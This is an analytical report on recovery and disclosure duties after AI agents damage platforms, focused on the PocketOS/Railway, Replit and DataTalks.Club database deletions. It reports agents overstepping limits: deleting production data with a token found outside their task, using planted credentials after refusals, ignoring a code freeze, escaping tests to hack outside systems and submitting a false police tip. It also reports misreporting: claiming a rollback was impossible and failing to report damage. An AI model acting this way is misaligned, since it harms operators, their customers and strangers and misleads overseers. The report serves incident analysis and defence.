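# Recovery and disclosure duties when AI agents cause damage on online platforms

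## Who is involved when an agent does damage, and how recovery is measured

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through software tools, usually in many steps and with little or no human approval of each one. People use agents to write and deploy software, manage cloud servers, edit records and fill in web forms. Since 2025 agents have deleted the live databases of the companies that ran them, broken into the systems of organisations that had no dealings with them, and sent false information to public websites. Somebody then has to restore the data, tell the people it concerns and work out from the records what happened. How much of this the parties owe one another, and how quickly, currently depends on rules that mostly predate agents: cloud contracts, breach-notification law, financial regulation and a handful of AI laws.

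### How an agent acts on a platform

A language model by itself only produces text. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the components that turn that text into action. Tools are what an agent can use, such as a browser, a coding environment or a bank account. Scaffolding is the code that converts the model's output into a request to a tool and passes the response back to the model. On a cloud service, the request is usually a call to an API (application programming interface), the set of commands the service accepts from other programs.

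The agent sends its command with a credential, such as a password, key or access token. If the credential is valid and covers the command, the platform carries out the command, as it would for an employee or a script with the same credential. The platform does not check what the operator asked the agent to do, so an agent told to tidy a test database can delete the live one if its token covers both.

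Agents also come across credentials that nobody meant them to have. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) report in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* that the coding agent that deleted the database of PocketOS, a supplier of software to car-rental firms, in April 2026 had found the token it used in an unrelated file. The researchers also planted an administrator's credential in a database table and had small open-weight models work in that database. The agents used the credential in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a request, but in most trials they never saw it. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, saw it in 70 trials and used it in 20.

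### The four parties

Four parties matter after an incident, and each usually holds a different part of what a recovery or an investigation needs.

| Party | Credential | Backups | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator**: the person or organisation that runs the agent and gives it access | Issues or stores it | Whatever it has set up itself | Instructions to the agent; the agent's session history |
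| **Developer**: the company that made the AI model | Normally none | None | Model inputs, outputs and reasoning, if the model runs on its servers |
| **Platform**: the service on which the agent acts, such as a cloud host, a code registry or a public website | Checks it and can revoke it | Often its own copies, some beyond customers' reach | Each call, with its time and credential |
| **Affected third party**: someone harmed by an agent they neither run nor agreed to deal with | None for the agent | Its own, if any | Its own access records |

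The platform is important to recovery because it may hold the backup that the operator needs. Kaya and colleagues summarise three deletions, at PocketOS, at the coding platform Replit and at the online learning community DataTalks.Club. In all three, the data came back from a copy that the agent could not reach. In two cases the operator did not control that copy either. DataTalks.Club recovered from a snapshot that the support staff of Amazon Web Services (AWS) held internally, and PocketOS recovered from its hosting provider's own backup.

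Logs are similarly scattered. The platform can show which command arrived and when, but the reason for it may appear only in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before acting. Ezell and colleagues point out that incident reporting relies largely on public information, which omits this kind of material because it may be sensitive. They want developers and deployers to retain it and give it to investigators on request.

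One organisation can occupy two of these positions. A company that tests its own model is both developer and operator. Replit supplied both the agent and the platform. A public website that receives false information from a stranger's agent is technically the platform, but in every other respect it is the affected third party.

### Three kinds of damage

In the simplest case, an authorised agent with a valid credential destroys its own operator's data, so the operator is also the main victim. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season and months of work. Customers who depend on the operator's data can also suffer, but any claim against the platform starts from the operator's contract with it.

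When an agent enters or alters a stranger's system, the operator and the victim often have no contract, and the victim may not know that an agent was involved. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists several similar events from the same summer, including one in which a Meta model breached an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test.

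An agent can also put false information into a public service. The service keeps running and loses no data, but people who rely on it may act on that information. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July 2026, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

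Some events fit more than one of these categories. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that another model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which Python programmers install code. The upload corrupts a public service, and any installation would spread the damage to a stranger's system.

### Five moments, from act to restoration

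Judging a response requires knowing when five events occurred: the act, its detection, its classification as an incident, notice to others, and restoration. A party can be quick at one step and very slow at another.

Damage is hard to detect because agents often fail to report it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 reports of agents that harmed files or could have done so. Among the reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and acknowledged the harm with an apology in 21%. In the experiments by Kaya and colleagues, the agent left no usable account in at least 20% of the trials that caused damage, mostly because it ran out of turns before it could report. Damage to a third party may take months to discover. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes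 three break-ins that the company found only by going back through transcripts of its tests. One of them had gone unnoticed for months, according to TechTarget.

Classification is the decision that an event belongs to a category with consequences under a law, a contract or an internal policy. It matters because most reporting deadlines run from "awareness", the moment when the law treats a party as knowing of an incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, defines an AI *incident* as an event that leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. A *hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The distinction is not easy to apply. When Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes in an editing task and the professor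 later recovered them, the OECD's Monitor labelled the event an incident, on the ground that the harm had materialised even though recovery was possible. A false murder tip that no detective ever read would arguably be neither an incident nor a hazard.

The Philadelphia police learned of that tip from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after the act. They criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). They found that the tip had already been marked as spam and that nobody had forwarded it, so the limited repair in this case came before the notice. The order of the five moments can vary, and a good outcome at one does not excuse a delay at another.

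### How engineers measure recovery

Organisations that plan for failures set two targets. The *recovery time objective* (RTO) is the longest time a service should stay down after a failure. Ohio State University, quoting the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it as the time a system's components can spend in recovery before the organisation's work suffers. The *recovery point objective* (RPO) limits data loss. NIST's glossary defines it as the point in time to which an organisation must recover data after an outage. In practice, engineers state it as the longest period of recent data they can accept losing.

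Suppose a booking service has an RTO of four hours and an RPO of one hour, and makes a backup every hour on the hour. An agent deletes its database at 14:40. Staff notice at 15:10 and have the service running again at 19:30, using the 14:00 backup. The service has lost 40 minutes of bookings, which is within the RPO. It was down for four hours and 50 minutes, including the 30 minutes before anyone noticed, so it missed the RTO by 50 minutes. Now suppose the agent's credential also let it delete the hourly backups, and the newest surviving copy dates from midnight. The service then loses 14 hours and 40 minutes of bookings, however fast the staff work. To be sure of meeting its RPO, the service needs hourly backups that the agent cannot delete.

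Both are internal targets, and a customer can enforce them only if the contract includes them. Cloud customers usually have a *service-level agreement* (SLA) instead. In this contract term, the provider promises a level of service, often a percentage of time the service will be available, and states what the customer gets if the provider misses it. The usual remedy is a *service credit*, a reduction of a later bill.

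*Soft delete* is a technical safeguard that hides data at once but erases it only after a waiting period, so that the customer can undo the deletion. If the waiting period is seven days, an operator who first notices the deletion on the eighth day may have lost everything. Similar defaults can help prevent permanent loss. In trials by Kaya and colleagues using databases with their default settings, agents' mistakes caused permanent loss of protected rows in none of 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, and in 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite. This difference overstates the risk to original data, because in more than half of all the trials with losses, only a backup copy of one table was lost. The researchers had also purged the change log from which a MySQL user might have rebuilt the data.

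RTO and RPO work well for measuring recovery when an agent deletes its operator's own data, but they fit other kinds of damage badly. A stranger whose system an agent has entered may have no outage and lose no data, but still have to replace every password and check every file. Recovering from a false tip means finding the entry, removing it and telling anyone who acted on it.

### How often this happens

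Nobody knows. Several counts exist, and each measures something other than the frequency of damage by agents.

The OECD monitor is the largest, with about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026. Its scope is very wide, and the entries for that month include job cuts at the airline Qantas and limits on new data centres in Norway. According to the OECD, software gathers clusters of news articles, language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, and the OECD does not verify the result. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. This suits agent incidents poorly, because companies have tended to disclose them weeks or months later and in instalments. Individual entries can also contain errors. For example, PocketOS, a car-rental software company, is listed under "Real estate" in the entry *AI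 Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

Incident numbers in the AI Incident Database, an older public collection of harms and near harms, had reached 1697 by September 2026. The consultancy RockCyber, citing the yearly AI Index, gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. These counts also cover AI in general. None of the newest entries in September concerned an agent that damaged a computer system. They included police officers who misused licence-plate readers and a transcription tool that added false drug use to a patient's record. The database depends on press and other public reports, so a company that quietly restores its data will not appear in it.

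Two more recent collections concentrate on agents. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by the data-security company Cyera, started from 7,246 public records dated September 2023 to May 2026. They used prompts to an AI model and then manual review to identify 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, of which 188 involved no outside attacker. They attribute 65 cases to deletion. The study's three incident categories add up to 218, which matches neither total. One of its examples, the exposure of customer records at Sears Home Services, looks like an ordinary misconfigured database. The study reports only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. Halamish and Tokarev link the rise to the spread of coding agents, which is plausible, but growing press interest would produce the same pattern. Cyera sells products against the risk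 it is counting. Its researchers also think that many incidents never become public, and their reasoning on that point is sound despite this commercial interest.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), whose employer also sells agent-security products, are more careful in *The Agent Incident Registry* about what their records can support. Of 487 records, 92 describe failures with no adversary, and in 87 of those a real party suffered harm. The 92 include 44 failures of physical autonomous machines that do not run on generative AI. In another 38, a generative system itself took the action, and 34 of those involved real harm. The authors warn against turning any of these counts into a rate, because nobody has counted the agent runs that ended well.

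Anthropic's reviews are unusual in stating how many runs or transcripts they covered. The company reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found that its models had compromised three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A later search of 481 million transcripts found four incidents, according to The Next Web. All four came from tests built by a single partner, with the safeguards of released products switched off, so the ratio is weak evidence about agents in ordinary use.

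Surveys suggest that there are many more incidents than the few hundred cases in the public collections. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, commissioned by the security vendor Zenity, 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year, with detection and response taking hours or days. Another vendor, Token Security, paid for a separate Cloud Security Alliance survey in January 2026, which had 418 responses, and helped write the questions. "Security incident" can cover anything from a refused login to a lost database, and vendors selling security products have no reason to interpret it narrowly. But even if only a tenth of the 47% had suffered real damage, the public collections would contain only a small share of the cases.

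## A deleted database: PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

PocketOS's customers, mostly car-rental firms, use its software to handle reservations, payments, customer records and vehicles. PocketOS hosts that software on Railway, a cloud platform. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS deleted the company's live database with one command. More than a day later, PocketOS still did not know whether the data existed anywhere. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote a public account while the data was still missing, and Railway published its own a few days later, describing its backups.

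### From the deletion to the recovery

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool from the company Anysphere, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that it was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch and, without asking, tried to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, the unit of storage that holds a customer's data on Railway. It looked for a token that would permit this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent then sent Railway's API a single request containing the token and the volume's ID, and the volume was gone nine seconds later.

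The volume held production data, the live records. It had the same name in staging and in production, according to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), an IBM article that draws on an interview with Crane. At least one commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, understood instead that the two environments shared one volume. The request identifies a volume by its ID, so a duplicate name could have misled the agent only earlier, when it picked the ID.

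Crane later asked the agent why it had done this, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. He calls the reply a confession. *Empty Pockets*, a column on The Daily WTF, a website about programming disasters, objects that a language model cannot report its reasons this way and only produces plausible text from the text it is given. The reply is therefore weak evidence of the cause, although anyone can check the rules it lists against the instructions PocketOS gave the agent.

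Crane detected the deletion almost immediately because he was at his computer and began receiving texts about failing systems. Within ten minutes he had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and its head of solutions in public messages on X. Cooper replied that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible".

The newest backup that PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. Restoring it let the company's customers work again, but without the last three months of bookings. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and the records of Stripe, a payment processor. Stripe was still billing customers who had joined in the past 90 days, but the restored database had no accounts for them. More than 30 hours after the deletion,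 Crane wrote, Railway could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Much of Saturday's manual work would have been unnecessary if Railway had told him on Friday evening that it held a copy.

The data came back on Sunday 26 April. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, an ABC News report (Leib, 2026), quotes Crane as saying that Cooper had the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper gave the same figure, counted from the moment he connected with Crane. That count excludes the time between Crane's first messages and that moment. Between 30 and 60 hours passed from Friday afternoon to the recovery on Sunday. It is also unclear when Cooper "found out", because Crane's original post quotes Cooper's reply on X but later complains that Cooper has not responded publicly.

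Accounts of the incident disagree on dates and durations. Leib calls Sunday the day after the incident, which would put the deletion on Saturday 25 April. But Crane, writing that Saturday, placed it on the previous afternoon, and Aquino and the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page also give Friday 24 April. The OECD monitor records a "30-hour outage", but 30 hours is roughly how much time had passed when Crane wrote his post. A reduced service was already running by then, and the missing data returned later. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) shows Crane's message about the recovery dated 27 April, probably because he sent it late on Sunday in America, when it was already Monday in Europe.

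The amount of recent data PocketOS ultimately lost is less clear. Railway says the customer has all its data, and Tom's Hardware describes the restoration as apparently complete. Neither gives the age of the copy Railway used, so the loss can't be measured against a recovery point objective. PocketOS would also have had to merge the recovered records with whatever its customers had entered into the three-month-old version since Friday.

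### Why the design of the platform mattered

A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to restore it, using a link that Railway sent by email. If a program sent the same instruction through the API, Railway deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, one of its engineers, confirms this difference. People mostly use the dashboard, but a coding agent is likely to use the API, which lacked the safeguard.

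Cooper told ABC News that the agent had called a "legacy endpoint", an old entry point to the API that lacked the delay. At least some people at Railway already knew about this gap. Railway's API documentation described the deletion as permanent, and an employee had explained the difference between the two routes to another customer 11 days before. Cooper was therefore mistaken about how his product worked when he first said that the deletion should not have been possible.

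The backups that customers set up for themselves gave no protection either. Railway's *Backups*, a documentation page from before the incident, lists daily backups kept for 6 days, weekly backups kept for 27 days and monthly backups kept for 89 days. All of these disappeared from PocketOS's view along with the volume. Crane says that Railway stores these backups in the same volume as the data, and he quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups." Abdelwahab describes a cascading delete, in which removing one item also removes the items attached to it, and says that this made the backups "look unavailable" in the interface. The Daily WTF also doubts that the copies were literally inside the volume. Wherever they were stored, PocketOS could neither see nor restore them during the incident, but the distinction may have mattered a great deal to Railway's engineers, who can bring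 back a copy that is merely hidden.

Railway also keeps what it calls disaster backups. According to Abdelwahab, it makes them whether or not a customer has set up backups, and stores them offsite for use after a hardware failure, a natural disaster or the loss of a data centre. He does not explicitly say that PocketOS's data came from one of these, and Cooper's statement to ABC News mentions both kinds of backup.

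### What the token allowed

The two companies contradict each other most directly on the token. Crane writes that Railway had no way of limiting a token to particular operations, environments or resources, so that every token was effectively a master key. He adds that nothing on the screen where PocketOS created this one warned of that. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access:

- an account token, which reaches everything in the account;
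- a workspace token, for one team's workspace;
- a project token, which a customer can narrow to one environment within a project;
- OAuth, a login method through which a user grants specific permissions to an outside application.

PocketOS's token had account-level scope, the widest type. Abdelwahab maintains that the right scope existed, but he concedes that the process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

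The Daily WTF's columnist tested this by creating a project token. Railway showed no warning and no list of permissions to choose from, because a token's scope depends on where in the product the user creates it. Even the narrowest token could do anything within its environment.

Railway therefore did let customers limit a token to one environment, despite Crane's claim, but he was right that its ordinary tokens could not be limited to particular operations. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But PocketOS needed its token to manage domains, and if those domains belonged to the production environment, even the narrowest project token that could manage them could also delete the production volume. Abdelwahab's claim that the right scope existed is hard to accept for this task, unless he means that a small company should have used OAuth for a routine script.

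### How far the fault was PocketOS's own

Many programmers who read Crane's post thought, with good reason, that he was blaming everyone but himself. The request to Railway carried a valid PocketOS token, which the company had left in a file its agent could read. PocketOS also relied on Railway for both its data and its current backups, even though Railway's documentation stated that deleting a volume would delete its backups. Commenters on Hacker News pointed to the 3-2-1 rule, a standard precaution that calls for three copies of the data on two kinds of storage, with one copy off-site. The Daily WTF infers from the three-month-old copy that PocketOS once made backups outside Railway's volumes and then stopped.

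When people said he had given the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to *Gone in 9 seconds*, an article in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. This is a poor defence, since an agent that can read a file can use the keys in it. Crane also wrote on Hacker News that PocketOS had followed Cursor's rules, believed that its keys were safe and trusted the backups of a widely used provider. The point about backups has some force, since most customers would expect a backup to survive the deletion of the original, whatever the documentation says.

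He also blames Cursor. The company advertises guardrails against commands that could destroy a production environment, and a "plan mode" that limits the agent to reading until the user approves its plan. A Hacker News commenter quoted a message from him saying that the agent was in plan mode at the time. If so, plan mode did not work as advertised. Tom's Hardware found no public response from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

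Critics were also sceptical of Crane's complaint that the API had asked for no confirmation. The Daily WTF argues that most cloud providers assume that anyone with the proper credential means what they ask for. Several programmers on Hacker News added that an agent trying to delete something would simply supply the confirmation. Others replied with counterexamples, such as the "deletion protection" setting on some Amazon Web Services products, which a customer has to switch off in a separate request before deleting. Google's Cloud SQL has the same setting, and it can also keep backups for some days after a customer deletes the database. An agent with enough permissions could switch off deletion protection. A waiting period before data is permanently erased is more reliable, because it works even if the agent never pauses. One commenter who put most of the blame on Crane still thought that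 providers should queue deletions for a few hours, since the extra storage costs very little.

PocketOS's mistakes explain much of why it lost the data, and they would matter a lot in any dispute over who should pay. They are much less relevant to how Railway should have responded, because Railway had a copy of the data and only Railway could confirm that. Also, the rental firms that lost their Saturday bookings had not chosen the token or the backup arrangements.

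### Crane's demands and Railway's changes

Crane ended his post by listing five things he thinks a platform should provide before it invites agents to use an API that can destroy data. Railway has provided some of them, fully or partly.

| Crane's demand | What Railway did or announced |
|---|---|
| A destructive operation needs a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, for example by text message or email | Added a 48-hour delay to API deletions; Railway's own dashboard agent presents destructive changes for the user to review |
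| Customers can limit tokens by operation, environment and resource | Promised to make the access level of each token clearer; announced no new limits by operation |
| Backups do not sit in the same volume as the data | Delayed the deletion of backups as well; pointed to its offsite disaster backups |
| Recovery SLAs exist, and providers publish them | Made no commitment in its account of the incident |
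| Safety does not depend only on written instructions to the model | Put the delay into the API itself, where it applies whatever the agent's instructions are |

The main change, which came quickly, is that every volume deletion is now a soft delete that lasts 48 hours. Soon after Crane's post, a customer, sungkhum, opened the support thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* and received confirmation that the API call now had the same two-day grace period as the dashboard. If this had been in place on 24 April, Crane could have undone the deletion within minutes.

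However, a 48-hour grace period is short for operators who don't notice a deletion as quickly as Crane did. If an agent deletes a rarely used database at 15:00 on a Friday and staff discover the loss at 09:00 on Monday, the grace period ended 18 hours earlier.

Abdelwahab also recommends that agents connect through Railway's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. Crane had criticised Railway for promoting this server the day before the deletion, although his agent did not use it. Abdelwahab says the server issues short-lived tokens for projects that the user selects and offers only a fixed set of tools, so an agent cannot "go rogue". This claims too much, because a fixed set of tools is safe only if none of them can do lasting harm.

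Railway has since given customers more ways to recover data themselves. *Point-in-time recovery* returns a database to its state at a chosen moment. According to Railway's documentation page *Point in time recovery*, the restored version appears as a separate service beside the original, which keeps running. Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026), published in September, describes a new command that can restore a database in Postgres, a widely used database program, to its state at, for example, 30 minutes earlier. Customers have to switch on point-in-time recovery before they need it, and switching it off deletes the archive it depends on. The same set of commands manages volume backups and their schedules, and Railway presents it as a tool for agents as well as people. An operator who gives an agent these commands may therefore be giving it control over the backups too.

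The demand for published recovery SLAs remains unmet, and it is the most relevant to what platforms owe after an incident. Crane complained that "we're investigating" is not an adequate reply after 30 hours. His experience suggests that an SLA would need two deadlines, one for telling the customer whether a recoverable copy exists and one for restoring it. Both companies say the restoration took half an hour. PocketOS spent nearly all of the wait without being told whether a recoverable copy existed, so an SLA that covered only restoration time might not have shortened it.

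### Two customers who did not get their data back from Railway

Cooper stepped in after Crane's post had begun to spread; by 29 April the post had more than 6.8 million views. Railway may have recovered the data because of the publicity, and a less visible customer might have lost it. Two threads on Railway's support forum allow a partial test of this. Neither customer attributes the loss to an agent, but the damage came from commands that an agent could also send.

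The first is the closer match. On 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, reported deleting, through the same API command, the wrong one of two volumes, the one with the production data. The customer asked whether Railway had any snapshot or backup in its own infrastructure. A Railway employee replied that the command deletes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard, but did not mention disaster backups. The customer wrote nothing further in the thread, and Railway's software later marked it as solved.

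According to Abdelwahab, Railway makes disaster backups for every customer, so one should have existed for this volume too. The employee may not have known that such a backup could be used to restore the volume, or may have had no authority to use it, or this volume may have had no usable backup. The employee also referred to a duplicate thread, so the customer may have received more help elsewhere. But according to the public record, two customers ran the same command within two weeks, and Railway told one that the data was gone but restored the other's data.

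The second case came in early May, after Railway had published its account. A customer, docrocket-mad, posted *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* about 20 minutes after a command had deleted the database's main schema, a named group of tables, and everything in it. The database held the booking, customer and financial records of a business that taught science to children. The customer had no backups on the dashboard and, citing Railway's post about PocketOS, asked for the same check of the disaster backups.

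The answer was no, because the deletion in the May case had happened inside the database, through a valid command from the customer, and Railway cannot reverse individual commands there. The volume itself was intact and working. PocketOS's agent, by contrast, had deleted the volume, which is an event in Railway's infrastructure, and Railway keeps safeguards against such events. The person who wrote the answer may not have been a Railway employee. The page does not identify them, and the thread was open to the community, with a $20 reward for a solution.

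The distinction is real, and the customer accepted it. A platform cannot easily tell from outside whether tables were deleted by mistake or on purpose, and soft delete on volumes does not protect against either. But the reason given does not fully answer the request. If disaster backups are periodic copies of whole volumes, one from the previous night would have contained the schema, and Railway could have restored it to a new volume without reversing any command. Railway may keep such copies only for deleted volumes, or restoring them on request may be too costly. Its account of the PocketOS recovery does not settle whether either is true. The customer, who was trying to rebuild the data from the database's own change log, said the account had arguably implied that Railway protects against more than it does.

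The two threads support part of the suspicion. Recovery depended on discretion, because no published rule entitled PocketOS to the copy used in its recovery, and an employee had recently told another customer in the same position that nothing could be done. It is plausible but unproven that publicity played a role. The order of events is consistent with that, but also with a small staff taking a weekend to work out whether recovery was possible. The May refusal is weak evidence either way, because the damage was of a different kind and that customer had no large audience.

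Soft delete now lets a customer who loses a volume undo the deletion within 48 hours without asking anybody. After that, or when the damage is inside the database and the customer has no backup, recovery still depends on what Railway's staff can find and are willing to do. Latent Space's *Railway*, a podcast interview with Cooper published in May 2026, puts that staff at 35 people for three million users, or about 86,000 users each. A company of that size can recover data by hand for an occasional customer, but it could not do so routinely if agents often caused such losses.

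## How deleted data is restored, and how long it takes: Replit and DataTalks.Club

PocketOS got its data back only when Railway's staff recovered it. Jason Lemkin and Alexey Grigorev also lost live databases to agents and recovered them. Lemkin already had a working rollback feature, but the agent told him it would not help. Grigorev had no usable backup of his own and waited about a day for AWS to restore the data.

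### Replit: a rollback that the agent called impossible

Replit hosts apps that people build by describing them to its agent. In July 2025 Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app there. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had repeated the freeze instruction eleven times in capital letters in the chat, but nothing in Replit enforced it. He also had not realised that the app used the same database for development and live data.

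The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that Replit's rollback did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version of this one, according to his posts quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Lemkin later found that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, which probably means he started the rollback himself.

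The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide contradicted the agent, listing database changes among the things a rollback reverts. Two months before the deletion, Soto (2025) had explained the mechanism in *Replit App History*, published on the website of Neon, which supplies Replit's databases. Neon keeps a history of all data changes, typically for up to seven days. When a user picks an earlier checkpoint, Replit asks Neon for a *branch*, a second version of the database as it stood at that moment. The branch points to data that Neon already holds, so nobody has to wait for a full copy. Replit then replaces the live database with the branch and restores the matching code.

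According to LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. That may explain the wrong answer, but an agent with perfect documentation could still misjudge what it has deleted. Kaya and colleagues advise operators to decide what to restore by comparing the database with its earlier state, not by trusting the agent's report.

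It is unclear how long Lemkin went without his data. LatestLY dates his posts about the deletion and the rollback to 18 July, while The Register dates the rollback post to 19 July. Masad described the restoration as a one-click process, so the agent's false answer probably delayed Lemkin longer than the rollback did.

Replit has since separated the development database from the live one, and according to its documentation, a checkpoint rollback no longer affects the live database. Users restore that database with a different tool, which by default can return it to any second in the past seven days. They can shorten this window to six hours, extend it to 28 days on some plans, or switch the tool off. The agent's answer of July 2025 would therefore be half right today, because a rollback would not restore the live database but the other tool could.

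### DataTalks.Club: a day's wait for a hidden snapshot

Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On the evening of 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a second website on AWS. He managed both sites with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform keeps a *state file*, a list of the resources it manages. Grigorev's own account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), describes four steps:

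1. Grigorev had a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing resources as missing and began to create them all again. He stopped it partway.
2. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. He brought over an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with the one that listed the live course platform.
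4. The agent proposed running "terraform destroy", which deletes everything in the state file, as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. Grigorev let it.

The command deleted the platform's servers, network and database, along with 2.5 years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop, but that mistake alone created only duplicates. Grigorev blames himself. The agent had advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he refused, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

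AWS backed up the database every night at 2:00. The event log still listed the latest backup, but Grigorev could not open it because the request that deleted the database had also specified deleting its automated snapshots.

The deletion happened at about 23:00. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev explains that he could not file a technical support request on his existing plan. So at about midnight he bought a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. AWS promised a reply within an hour and replied in 40 minutes, confirming that it held a snapshot he could not see. Between 1:00 and 2:00 a support engineer spoke to him by phone and passed the case to an internal team. The platform was back online at about 22:00, about 23 hours after the deletion, which Grigorev rounds to 24.

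One of the restored tables had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev doesn't mention any missing work, but if AWS restored the 2:00 snapshot, it was 21 hours old when the agent ran the command and could not have contained homework that students submitted in those 21 hours.

AWS took more than 21 hours to make the snapshot available after confirming that it existed, and Grigorev does not explain why. Copying the data was a small part of the wait, since the script he now uses to build a new database from the latest backup every night takes 20 to 30 minutes. He was better placed than PocketOS because he knew after 90 minutes that a copy existed. He spent part of the wait rebuilding the servers and preparing an empty database for the data.

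### What each method can and cannot undo

Undoing a *soft delete* takes seconds because the data was only hidden and doesn't have to be moved. The waiting period before permanent deletion can be short, however. Kaya and colleagues note that ClickHouse, an analytics database, keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds by default. Railway's period is 48 hours, which is still too short if staff notice the loss on the third day.

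A *snapshot* is a copy of the data as it stood at one moment. To use it, the operator creates a new database from the snapshot, checks it and points the application at it. The new database lacks everything written since the snapshot. Snapshots can repair bad edits as well as deletions, if one from before the damage still exists. They are no help if they disappear with the database, as Grigorev's did.

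*Log replay*, also known as point-in-time recovery, restores changes made between snapshots. The database records each change in a log. After a mistake at 14:40:10, the operator restores the last full backup and replays the log up to 14:40:09. Kaya and colleagues tested this with scripted mistakes on four databases. Without preparation, 68 of 80 mistakes caused permanent loss. None did with each vendor's minimum backup, which included a change log on three of the four databases. Nobody wrote legitimate data between the backup and the mistake, which made the test easier. On MySQL and MariaDB, the restoration left an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created, so an operator has to check accounts separately. PostgreSQL and MariaDB do not keep the necessary log unless someone turns it on.

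After a restoration, Replit's tool can take the database further back in time but not forward again, so a user who picks too early a time loses good data. The user can check a date first in a read-only preview, but this may not work for dates before the database's password was last changed. An operator who replaces a leaked password straight after an incident, as most would, may therefore be unable to preview the data as it was before the incident.

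An *offsite copy under separate credentials* works like a snapshot, but the agent's credentials do not give access to it. Grigorev now exports his data every night to storage that Terraform does not manage. The export would survive another "terraform destroy", but it is in the same AWS account, so an agent with broad enough permissions there could still delete it. Exporting to an account the agent has no credentials for would be safer.

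Restoring the operator's databases cannot undo every effect of an agent's actions. If an agent books the wrong flight, the airline's booking stays in place after the operator's records are restored. The remedy is a *compensating action*, which offsets the original one, such as a cancellation, a refund or a published correction. Database researchers call a series of steps, each paired with a compensating action, a *saga*, an idea that *POLAR* (2026) traces to 1987. Compensation rarely restores the earlier state exactly. The customer has still seen the wrong charge, and the airline may keep a fee.

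| Method | What it undoes | When it fails | Recent data lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft delete | Deletion of a whole volume, database or file | The waiting period has ended, or the damage is inside the database | None |
| Snapshot | Deletions and bad edits | The agent can delete the snapshots, or they all postdate the damage | Everything since the snapshot |
| Log replay | Deletions and bad edits | The log was off or has expired | Good changes made after the chosen moment |
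| Offsite copy, separate credentials | Deletions and bad edits, even if the agent controlled the operator's whole account | The copy is too old, or nobody has tested it | Everything since the copy, often a day |
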